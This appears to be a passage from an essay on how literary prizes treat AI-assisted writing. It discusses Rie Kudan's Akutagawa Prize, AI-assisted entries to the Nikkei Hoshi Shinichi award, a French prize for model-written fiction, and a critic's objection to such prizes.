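Prize organizers have had much less trouble with writers who disclose their use of AI. In January 2024 Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She said that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, and she kept the prize. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, James Yu's list of such cases, records that she later gave a much smaller figure, about one page out of 143. The novel contains an AI that answers questions, and she drew on ChatGPT's output for its replies.

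The difference between her two figures shows how hard it is to put a percentage on AI use. Counting the words a model supplied gives a different answer from counting the pages it influenced. If a rule allowed "up to 5%", writers would have to guess which count the organizers meant.

The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize for very short fiction, accepts work made with AI. According to Yu, its organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 award, or 23%, as partly created with AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage.

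"Partly created" covered very different uses of AI. In the grand prize winner, "Genome Tower", AI had apparently supplied only the name of a disease. Rino Takinouchi, who won an excellence award, started from material by ChatGPT, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and wrote a new ending. Another winner, En Shijima, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing", which would also describe what the editors of *I Am Code* did. The 23% is therefore the share of entrants who admitted using AI, and gives little indication of how much of the fiction came from a machine.

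The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a new French prize for fiction written by a language model, opened in October 2026 and offers the winner help getting the manuscript published. Each entrant must submit the prompts and explain the process. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, published in Prospect, Dancey-Downs notes the reversal that these entrants have to prove a person did not do the writing.

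She calls the prize a "dispiriting provocation". She argues that companies trained their models on books without the authors' consent, and that a prize for the results rewards the theft while writers are organizing against it. In March the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, had introduced a "Human Authored" logo for books. In October it helped launch a charter on the ethical use of AI, but withdrew about a week later after its members objected.

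Disclosure answers the charge of deceit, which caused most of the damage in the other cases, but it doesn't answer her objection, because an entrant can disclose every prompt and still have used a model trained on other people's books. The prize's rules also ask for information that publishers of machine writing have often left out since 2019. If entrants have to say how many drafts they threw away as well as which prompts they used, readers will be able to judge how much of the winning novel's quality came from selection.
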